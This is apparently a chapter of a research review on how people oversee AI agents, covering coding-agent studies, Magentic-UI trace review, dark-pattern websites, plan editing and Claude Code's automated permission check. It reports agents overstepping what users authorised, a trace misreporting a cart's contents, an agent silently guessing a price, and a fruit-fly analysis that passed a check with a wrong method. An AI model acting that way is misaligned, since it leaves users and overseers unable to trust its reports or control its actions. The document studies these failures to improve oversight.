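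Unwarranted agreement is probably the hardest kind of error for a companion's user to notice. In the AI Watchdog experiment, people flagged excessive agreement and flattery only 4.0% of the time, and followed 77.0% of the recommendations that came with it, the highest rate for any tactic. If a user says her sister has stopped caring about her and the companion warmly agrees, the reply contains no date or figure she could check. Her sister could correct it, but the user may now be less likely to call her.

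## Programmers who move from code completion to coding agents

Code is easier to check than a companion's advice, because a programmer can run it and see what happens. Programmers have also used AI both as a tool and as an agent for the same kind of work. With code completion, AI suggests the next few lines as the programmer types, and she accepts, edits or ignores them. A coding agent takes a task in plain language, edits files, runs commands and tries again when something fails. Comparing the two shows what people gain by delegating and how much of the result they still understand.

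### Twenty Copilot users try an agent

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 students in April and May 2025 who regularly used GitHub Copilot but had never used an agent. Copilot completes code and answers questions in a chat panel. The agent was OpenHands, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each student did one type of task with both systems, spending 40 minutes with each. The types were collecting and analysing data from the web, adding a feature to an existing program, and fixing a bug in an existing program. The researchers drew on problems that OpenHands had failed to solve alone.

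Students solved 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with the agent (p = 0.02). The paper calls this a 35% increase, but it is an increase of 35 percentage points. A correct solution took 25.1 minutes of the student's time with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent, excluding any time students spent watching the agent work. Including the agent's working time raises the second figure to 27.9 minutes, so the agent reduced students' effort but not the total time. These averages cover only correct solutions, which at those success rates means about five with Copilot and twelve with the agent.

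Chen and colleagues asked students how well they understood the output but did not test them. Of the students, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, and the overall preference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). One student found the agent's work "kind of hidden". Another asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. A third had not expected it to create ten files with more than 1,000 lines each. Students ran the code themselves with Copilot, but they often asked the agent to run the code and explain what it had changed, so they relied on its own account of its work.

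The study only partly compares code completion with an agent, because students mostly had Copilot write code through its chat panel and made little use of completion. Both systems are much older than current ones. People with more experience of agents might also find an agent's work easier to follow.

### Understanding code that an agent wrote

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well students understood code they had produced with an AI assistant. Fifty-four computer science students built a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe, each using one of two randomly assigned assistants built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited their files. The other was a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, all the students answered 12 questions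 about their own code, seeing only short excerpts of it.

Students with the agent built more accurate websites in less time, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a large difference. The gap appeared in three of the four types of question, including which functions the code contained and what a given piece was for. It did not clearly appear when students had to predict how changing a piece of code would affect the website, which is probably the skill a reviewer needs most. Part of the gap may therefore just be poorer memory for code the students had never typed.

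Both groups then added features using only the limited chatbot. Students who had used the agent did about as well as the others, because they started with better websites. Among students with equally accurate first websites, those who had used the agent did worse. This adjusted comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one, since the assistant affected how good the first website was.

These students recognised that they had learned less about their work, unlike the Turkish students who used GPT Base, but they still preferred the agent. Closer review may have helped a little. Seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for six who let changes through by sending the next request. But the students who accepted changes file by file knew more about web programming beforehand, and they still scored below the chatbot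 group's average.

Some understanding may already be lost when people generate code in a chat. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, planted errors in short programs that 35 participants had just produced. On average, participants found 11% more of the errors and took 20% less time when they had written the code themselves than when they had generated it by chat. Working code is also a poor sign of understanding. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes one experienced Copilot user who could not explain their own program, which passed 112 of 136 tests, and another who explained theirs well although it passed only 31.

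### Four forms of oversight work

Developers who use agents at work do much of their oversight before the agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and described four forms of this work.

Some developers set limits for the agent beforehand. One kept a list of things it must never delete, and another maintained a file of standing instructions that explained the codebase. But several felt they had little control over what the agent did, and some just used the default settings.

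Developers drafted plans with the agent and split large tasks into pieces they could test separately. When an agent kept misinterpreting a task, one developer wrote the central piece of code and left the rest to the agent. It is hard to know how much to specify. If a developer describes a route from X to Y with a break at T, the agent may write code for exactly that route, whereas a good programmer would also let the user choose how long the break lasts.

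Most developers rarely monitored the agent while it worked. They glanced at its log, or took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. The reasons the agent gave could sound confident but be wrong, and correcting it midway often failed, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the request and start again. These developers mostly delegated small tasks, so skipping live monitoring was less risky than it would be on a long task.

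Developers reviewed the agent's changes afterward by reading them and running tests. One approved every line, because colleagues would need to know how the code worked. But unfamiliar code takes longer to read, and another developer spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. After each correction, developers felt they had to review everything again, in case the agent had changed something else.

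To check the agent's work faster, developers judged its plan instead of its code, skimmed its summaries, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. These shortcuts fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss an error. One developer gave two agents the same request and trusted the result more if they agreed. This helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. In the used-car experiment, people also took agreement as a sign of accuracy when it was not one.

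Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviewer asked what developers did before, during and after a run, so the division into four forms partly reflects the questions. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread of work in a separate study, *The Work Behind Delegation*. They watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents on their own projects and identified seven stages, including planning, waiting, fixing code by hand and updating instructions for later use. They had shown participants an older model of supervision before asking them to draw their own, which may have influenced the result.

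### What 203 developers said about supervision

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September 2026. Most (83%) said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, most often understanding and reviewing code they had not written.

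Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Agreement was stronger among those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks (a correlation of 0.24) and those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding (0.22). Both correlations are weak, and the other eight activities showed no significant link. Demanding supervision may lead people to approve code they don't understand, but not understanding the code may also make supervision harder. Wu and colleagues leave the direction of the link for later research.

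The freedom developers gave the agent varied little with the kind of work. In ratings on a scale from close supervision to independent work, differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation, while differences between activities, such as documentation and security, accounted for only 2%. Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving the actions it asked to take. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of its code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

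Developers in the survey also said what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable responses, 115 (66%) mentioned more reliable work, and 104 (59%) mentioned at least one of three features: a view of what the agent does and why (35%), limits on what it may access or change (34%), and a way to undo its mistakes (19%). The survey did not test whether these features would improve oversight.

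All the answers are self-reported, and the sample was not designed to represent developers in general. Nearly two thirds of respondents lived in the United States. Wu and colleagues excluded 251 responses completed too quickly, which probably removed many careless or automated answers but perhaps also some genuine ones.

### The argument that agents wear away oversight

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to AI agents, and put much of the blame on how companies design the agents. They argue that agent interfaces show what the system can easily display rather than what the user needs to know to judge each step.

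Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that poor oversight could make later agents harder to oversee. Companies use people's approvals and ratings to train and evaluate AI systems. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads well, the approval may count as a success, and training may then favour plans that are easy to skim and approve. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test it.

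The position paper reports no new experiment. It cites the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, developers' accounts of losing focus, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. None of these shows that developers become worse at reviewing code after months with an agent. The experiment by Balepur and colleagues measured how well students understood one new program after one session, so it doesn't show a lasting loss of skill either.

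One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a plan is still unfolding. That makes oversight harder, but it does not show that people cannot get better at it. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that no log can help a reviewer who is exhausted or lacks expertise.

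Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose changes to work as well as to software. Like Bainbridge, they want people to keep doing the task by hand regularly. They also suggest rotating reviewers and planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Planting errors would measure oversight far more directly than a survey can, but the researchers acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance.

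Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, give examples from a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly was close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The researchers found the error only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

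A researcher at the laboratory also described a mistake an agent can make when it moves data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. Every label on a video of a walking fly is then off by one frame, but the code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible.

Like Gaube and colleagues, Passi and Singh conclude that a user can intervene only if she understands what is happening and has enough control to act. But giving her more information may not help. They describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages (7,230 words) to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They want the companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility for oversight, so that users do not take the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

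The fruit-fly case is good evidence that checking only the final answer can miss a serious error, but the fieldwork does not measure how often this happens. Passi also co-wrote the interview study and the position paper, so the three do not independently confirm one another.

### Finishing work that was out of reach

The main argument for delegation is that it lets people finish work they could not do before. Chen and colleagues have some evidence for this. Students solved the two data-analysis problems only when they had the agent, and most of them strongly agreed that it let them accomplish new tasks. One student added a feature to a large plotting library without knowing how its code was organised. The students only partly understood the code they produced with the agent, but without it they often could not produce working code within 40 minutes.

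Maes defended delegation in much the same way in 1997, saying she was happy to leave her car to a mechanic. That kind of trust may be enough for a prototype or a personal website. But people who delegate a task because they lack the skill to do it will often lack the skill to check it too. About 40% of the students' attempts with the agent did not produce a correct solution, and the study does not report how often the students knew this.

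The developers interviewed had years of experience but faced the same problem. Several trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. This developer had read every line and thought the code looked fine, but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

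## Magentic-UI and the review of a web agent's work

A web agent's results should be easier to check than a coding agent's, because almost anyone can tell whether a museum ticket is for the right day, while few people can judge code in a language they don't know. Checking how the agent reached a result is harder, because it may visit many pages to produce one answer, and the user must watch it work or read its trace. Microsoft researchers built an interface to make this easier, then tested how well people caught the agent's errors with it.

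### Planning, takeover, approval and the trace

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, draws up a plan and assigns its steps to other agents, which browse the web, run code or read files. It treats the user as another member of the team, so it can also assign steps to the user, such as solving a CAPTCHA.

Before the agents start, the user sees the plan as a list of steps in plain language. She can edit the steps, ask for a new plan, or accept it. If the plan is to search Amazon for a Microsoft laptop charger, she can send the agent to Microsoft's shop instead. The plan is a shared representation of the kind Heer recommended, because the agent carries out the same steps that the user edits. But the agent chooses its own actions within each step, and the researchers often saw it do more than the step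 described.

The browser is part of the interface, so the user can pause the agent, click on the page herself and then hand control back. The agent can also ask her for help, but it is instructed to do its best with the other agents first.

Approval prompts depend on whether an action can be undone. The developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a separate language model checks whether each click needs approval. Users can also list the websites that the agent may visit without approval.

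In the trace, finished steps fold away under short summaries, but the user can open them again or ask the agent about its answer.

### The guessed price of an aquarium ticket

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this trace, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. Several of the researchers had helped build Magentic-UI, which makes their unflattering results more credible.

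In the earliest study, participants had the agent do three tasks at the same time: put a pizza in an online shopping cart, collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium answers.

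The aquarium question concerned two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old who would visit four times in a year. Let A be the price of an adult day ticket, Y the youth price and P the total cost of the passes. If the two-year-old gets in free, the family saves

4 × (2A + Y) − P

The method is simply to find the prices, multiply and subtract. But in six runs the agent could not find the youth price, so it guessed and carried on. A guess $5 too low makes the savings $20 too low, even though the plan and the arithmetic are correct. Only three participants noticed the guess, and none of them got the right answer.

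The agent had also made choices that the question left open. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation, based on the average, the highest or the weekend price. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family did not live in Washington State, although residency affects the price. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers did not count such default choices as errors unless a participant had specified something else, so even more answers might have been judged wrong under a stricter standard.

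The trace can also be wrong. When one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order, the log listed three items as added. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

Often, though, the record contains evidence of the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed failed runs of AI agents and found that 72% contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. The study looked at agents checking their own or each other's work, but a person skimming a long trace can easily miss the same evidence.

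### Three ways to summarise a trace

Participants had found the trace wordy and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited answer gave a short justification whose key phrases linked to screenshots. The third display listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. For example, a search for a Friday train ticket would have to cover Fridays, and an agent looking for a museum membership might assume that the family would bring no guests.

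Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, judged finished answers with each display. They could mark an answer as right, wrong or impossible to confirm from the information given. The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 s |
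| Cited answer | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 s |

People judged both right and wrong answers most accurately with the list of requirements and assumptions, so it does not seem to have just made them more suspicious. But the list also took the longest to use, and it beat the flowchart by only six judgments on wrong answers. Each display was used with a different set of three questions, and the flowchart's may have been harder. The researchers also accepted "impossible to confirm" as a correct judgment for both wrong answers shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays. The ranking is therefore a reasonable basis for designing another interface, but weak evidence that one display is better than another.

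### Why a sensible process persuades

When participants wrongly accepted an answer, half of them at some point explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A reasonable process is some evidence of a correct answer, since an agent that skips an obvious step has probably made a mistake. Participants caught some errors by judging the process, such as when the agent never checked whether the author of a hiking review had children.

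But a summary of the process mostly describes what the agent set out to do, while many errors occur when it carries out a step. In the aquarium task, a flowchart might show "find ticket prices", then "calculate savings". A user would probably have chosen the same steps, so the diagram looks right to her even though one of the prices is a guess. The fruit-fly analysis that Passi and Singh describe had the opposite problem, because its plausible answer concealed a bad method.

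Some participants accepted wrong answers because the display contained screenshots that seemed relevant, and several did not look at every screenshot that supported a claim. As with the links in the Theta experiment, evidence may reassure people even when they do not examine it.

The list of requirements leaves out the agent's process, and people using it went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited answer, because they could not tell how the separate facts fitted together. A record of the pages an agent visited also cannot show a better source that it never found. One participant complained that they could check an answer only by following the path the agent had taken.

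### Green check marks and false confidence

For their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant the result was unknown, and a red X meant something contradicted the requirement. Clicking on an item took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace, about five minutes each. Half of the answers were wrong. For example, one gave the savings from art museum passes as $195 instead of $265.

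The counts in this table come from working backwards from the published averages. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| All judgments correct | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time when an error was found | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
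| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught no more errors with the new interface than with the original trace, and overreliance was 46% with both. The small rise in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the original trace. The new interface sped up verification only for the errors people caught, which they found about 41 seconds sooner.

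With the original trace, people who wrongly accepted an answer were less confident than those who rightly accepted one, but with the new interface the two groups were about equally confident. This may be the most worrying result, because doubt prompts a user to check again before paying for something.

The study is very small, however. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. For the time taken to find errors, g was −0.65 (95% confidence interval −1.54 to 0.12), so the new interface may not have been faster. For accuracy, g was 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94), which is compatible with a large improvement or a moderate decline. For the rise in confidence after wrongly accepting an answer, g was 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88), so the rise could be negligible or very large. That estimate rests on 11 judgments with each interface, some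 of which must have come from the same people. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which could have hidden a difference between the designs.

The green check marks are a plausible cause of the false confidence, although the researchers did not test their effect separately. The marks only repeated the agent's own account, even though a check mark looks like the result of an inspection. The researchers prepared them by hand from the trace, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as complete also got a green check mark. One participant said the system seemed "100% confident" because of the check mark.

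The check mark would be more useful if it depended on evidence that did not come from the agent. For the pizza order, a separate program could open the cart and count the items. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* supports this approach, because independent judges and fresh checks of the environment could catch most of the failures it examined. It also cites research finding that a verifier adds little if it has only the same information as the agent it checks.

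*HANSEL* (2026) lets users interact with the evidence for a web agent's result instead of reading the agent's explanation, and its user study found that this made verification more efficient. The 96 real agent runs the researchers collected averaged about 12 steps and 5 web pages each, so even fairly ordinary tasks leave a lot to review. More efficient verification does not necessarily mean that people catch more errors, as the new Magentic-UI display showed.

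### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

A review of the finished trace may come too late if the agent has already agreed to something on the user's behalf. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied people who watched an agent use manipulative websites. These sites contained "dark patterns", designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data.

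The researchers built 16 websites, each with one such trick. Twenty-two participants used eight of the sites themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator, a web agent, on the other eight. To supervise it, they watched recorded videos that showed its plan on one side and its actions on the other. The researchers counted letting the video run as approval and skipping it as disagreement.

Tang and colleagues write that people avoided manipulation more often in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised the agent. But their table shows that avoidance rose in ten tasks, fell in two, and did not change in four where everyone avoided the manipulation either way. Averaged across the tasks, avoidance rose from about 72% to 85%.

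Much of this improvement may have come from Operator rather than from the people supervising it. The researchers chose it as the most careful of six agents. In their earlier tests without a supervisor, it avoided the trick on 11 of the sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. On those five, participants avoided the trick about 33% of the time when working alone and 54% when supervising. So supervision still seems to have helped when the agent left the decision to a person, but supervisors made the wrong choice nearly half the time. When the site pushed users to register an unnecessary account, only 25% of supervisors avoided registering, compared with 40% of people working alone.

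Participants often avoided tricks without recognising them. They stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This is a form of control, because a supervisor doesn't always need to know exactly what is wrong. But it seems closer to the general caution that friction produced in earlier experiments than to better judgement, and the study did not measure how often people stopped harmless actions.

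Participants also seem to have noticed less when they supervised the agent. They reported noticing no manipulation 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. The difference is small, but participants' comments support it. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen, and one "did not even see" the others. Eight described switching between the plan and the live actions, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

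An agent can record a problem and then ignore it. In one test without a supervisor, Claude 3.7 noted a duplicate item that the website had slipped into the shopping cart, but checked out anyway. When people used that site on their own, 70% noticed the extra item and corrected it. A supervisor who followed only the agent's progress towards the checkout could miss an extra item that she would have noticed if she were shopping herself.

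### Editing a plan before the agent acts

A user might do better to correct an agent's plan at the start if supervision and review come too late or reveal too little. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5. The agent handled six simulated tasks, including exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. Some participants could edit its plans, some could correct its actions, some could do both and the rest could do neither.

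The researchers scored trust as calibrated when a participant trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. Trust was calibrated about 50% of the time on average in every group. Three of the six original plans were flawed, so a person who trusted every plan would also have scored 50%. Participants came close to trusting every plan. Their trust was calibrated 75% to 97% of the time on tasks with flawless plans, but only 3% to 27% of the time on tasks with flawed ones.

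This measure is harsher than it looks, because a flawed plan could still work. In the credit-card task, the agent succeeded 78% of the time when nobody intervened, yet anyone who trusted its imperfect plan scored zero. The currency task is a clearer failure, because its plan combined a purchase and a sale in one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it always left one out, but few participants distrusted the plan.

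Editing raised success on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it made all three flawless plans worse on average. Success on the alarm task, for example, fell from about 92% to 79%. Participants deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them, so some may have removed details the agent needed, though the study does not establish this.

Correcting the agent's actions as it worked clearly helped in one task, which involved choosing an itinerary for Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. When participants could step in, success rose from about 5% to 23%. They could see the mistake when the agent made its choice, because they could compare the itinerary with the request. Across all six tasks, neither form of involvement reliably improved the results, and involvement made the work more demanding.

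Current agents would probably make few of these mistakes, so plan editing would be riskier if people still changed correct plans. The experiment is a good reason not to treat an edited plan as an approved one, because a user may edit one part of a plan and accept a flaw in another.

### Repairing a plan while the agent works

*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that operates ordinary software through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The system's plan remains on the screen, where both the user and the system can revise it throughout the task, and a history shows each version and what prompted the change.

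At any time t, the plan P consists of completed steps C and pending steps U:

P(t) = (C(t), U(t))

A revision in Plover can change the plan's remaining steps but not the completed ones. If the agent has filled in three fields of a form and is about to use the wrong menu, the user can correct the menu step without losing the first three. She can edit the step, explain the problem in words, or mark the right target on a screenshot. Plover then shows the proposed changes next to the current plan, and she decides whether to accept them. Plover also suggests a repair on its own when the agent repeats its actions and the screen stops changing.

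The researchers ran Plover on 38 difficult computer tasks, and without help it failed or only partly succeeded on 26. When they repeated those 26 with human corrections, Plover fully succeeded on 17 and partly on 6, with about two interventions per task. The interventions were all short, and none required code or knowledge beyond what was on the screen.

However, the person making the corrections was the paper's first author, who knew the system and could recognise its failures, so the result is an upper bound, as Venkatesan and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not rerun the 26 tasks without help, and some might have succeeded on a second attempt. Still, the experiment gives good reason to think that many failures can be fixed without starting again, once somebody has found them. Failures were harder to repair when an early planning error had affected many later steps, as in two of the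 three tasks that still failed.

### Control and the feeling of control

Of these designs, repairing a plan or taking over the browser gave users the most control because they could change what the agent did next, but they could use that control only if they knew what was wrong. Mozannar and colleagues found a similar effect when a language model played the user on 162 test questions. Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with a simulated user that had notes on how to solve each question. Part of that gain came from the simulated user answering in the 18% of tasks where the agent gave no answer.

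An approval prompt gives users control over one action. Participants wanted it for payments and emails, but half thought it unnecessary for adding an item to a cart. The guard in Magentic-UI checks for actions that are hard to undo. Estimating a ticket price is not one of them, so the agent could get the aquarium answer wrong without triggering a prompt.

The trace and the check marks mostly gave people a feeling of control. They could inspect everything, and the new display made them more confident, but they accepted as many wrong answers as before. Editing a plan in advance gave them some actual control because it changed what the agent did, though often for the worse.

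The Magentic-UI paper reports a user study with 12 people. It appears to be the same study as the one with the aquarium tickets, since the tasks and quotations match. The interface scored 74.58 out of 100 for usability, and three quarters of participants found it easy to use. One participant felt confident letting it run several tasks in the background because it seemed to have so many safeguards. The same participant noticed that the agent was not taking the aquarium prices from the official website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

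## Approval prompts in Claude Code and the automated check that replaced them

Magentic-UI asks for approval only before actions that may be hard to undo. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A developer therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away, and some turned off all the prompts with an option called "dangerously skip permissions".

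In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It was optional at first, then became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An update of 22 October extended the default to new sessions in most Claude apps from the following week. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Automated runs with no user present still started in manual mode, as did sessions in organisations with special settings for US medical privacy law.

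### What the check judges

In auto mode, the agent can generally read files and edit those in the project folder without review, because developers can inspect and undo such edits with version control, software that records each change. The automated check reviews most shell commands and most actions that reach outside the project.

The check has to decide what an action would really do and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same project). If the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server, the check should stop it, because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. Likewise, a user who says "cancel my job" has not authorised the agent to cancel whichever job has the most similar name.

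The check evaluates an action using the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not use them to cause a bad decision. Leaving out the pages and files keeps hostile text in them from influencing the check directly.

A fast filter flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reasons about them. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%. But the second pass also lets more dangerous actions through. The full check missed 17% of the 52 real cases of overstepping that Anthropic collected, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something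 the user said as consent to it.

When the check blocks an action, the user usually gets no prompt. The agent receives the reason and tries another approach, and the user can find the blocked action in a list and allow it. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the system goes back to prompting the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. It also prompts the user when a rule they wrote requires it, and the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project. Users can still choose plan mode, in which the agent edits nothing until they approve its plan.

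### Users who approve 97% of prompts

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that people had largely stopped reading the prompts. Users approve 97% of them (the March article gave 93%), but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are inattentive. If 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97%. Rejecting a plan is also a different kind of decision from rejecting a command, since a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. But users see a plan once, in plain language, before the work starts, and they plausibly give it more thought than a shell command that comes after dozens of others.

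The steps users took to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. Auto mode adds a safeguard for these users, but Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

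### One dangerous command among the prompts

To compare the automated check with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

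| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column gives the strongest evidence against human review. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. If these testers had reviewed everything the check allowed, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

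Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the decline in vigilance that Bainbridge described. But Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the command appeared, so the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

The testers were also paid to work on code that wasn't theirs, so they had little reason to protect it if, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, people check only when the benefit to them exceeds the effort. A developer working on her own machine has more to lose, but she may also have answered thousands of such prompts before, so the true rate for developers could be higher or lower than 13.6%. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so we can't calculate their discernment.

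Anthropic also has a commercial interest in reducing interruptions, which lets the agent work for longer. The company reports that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes proposed for a project), but these users had chosen auto mode and may have been more productive anyway. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constant prompts. He notes, however, that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version on deliberately ambiguous requests, a much harder workload than ordinary use, and found that it missed most of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

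### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose users had agreed to share data. An AI model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 means something like deleting rows from a live database. It also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

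Auto mode was still optional, so the users who chose it may have worked on different tasks or given clearer instructions. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and the comparison could reverse if auto mode sessions were flagged more often.

Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. At the published rates, about six of the manual sessions and seven of the auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse. Auto mode is worse whenever its sessions are flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. These session counts are invented, and Anthropic does not publish the real ones. But auto mode sessions may well run longer, which would give the agent more opportunities to do something that gets flagged. The published data are compatible with auto mode being safer, but they don't show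 that it is.

### Threats in a browser game

People catch many more threats when they expect them. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the developer Wauters (2026) analysed a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over 40,000 plays produced 409,000 decisions. The average player caught about two thirds of the threats, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%.

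About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew that the point was to find them. Real agents propose dangerous commands far more rarely. Players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands. They blocked the routine step of clearing out old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, some by refusing every command, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

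Players missed the most obviously destructive commands least often, at 11.7%. They missed 35% of the commands that exceeded the agent's scope, such as reading stored passwords. The command they missed most often, at 64.7%, ran a script with an innocent name. The agent's log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside server, so most players probably hadn't read or understood the log. A prompt that shows only the command lacks the information a user needs to judge it, and users may not use that information even when it appears nearby.

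### The asking threshold for inattentive users

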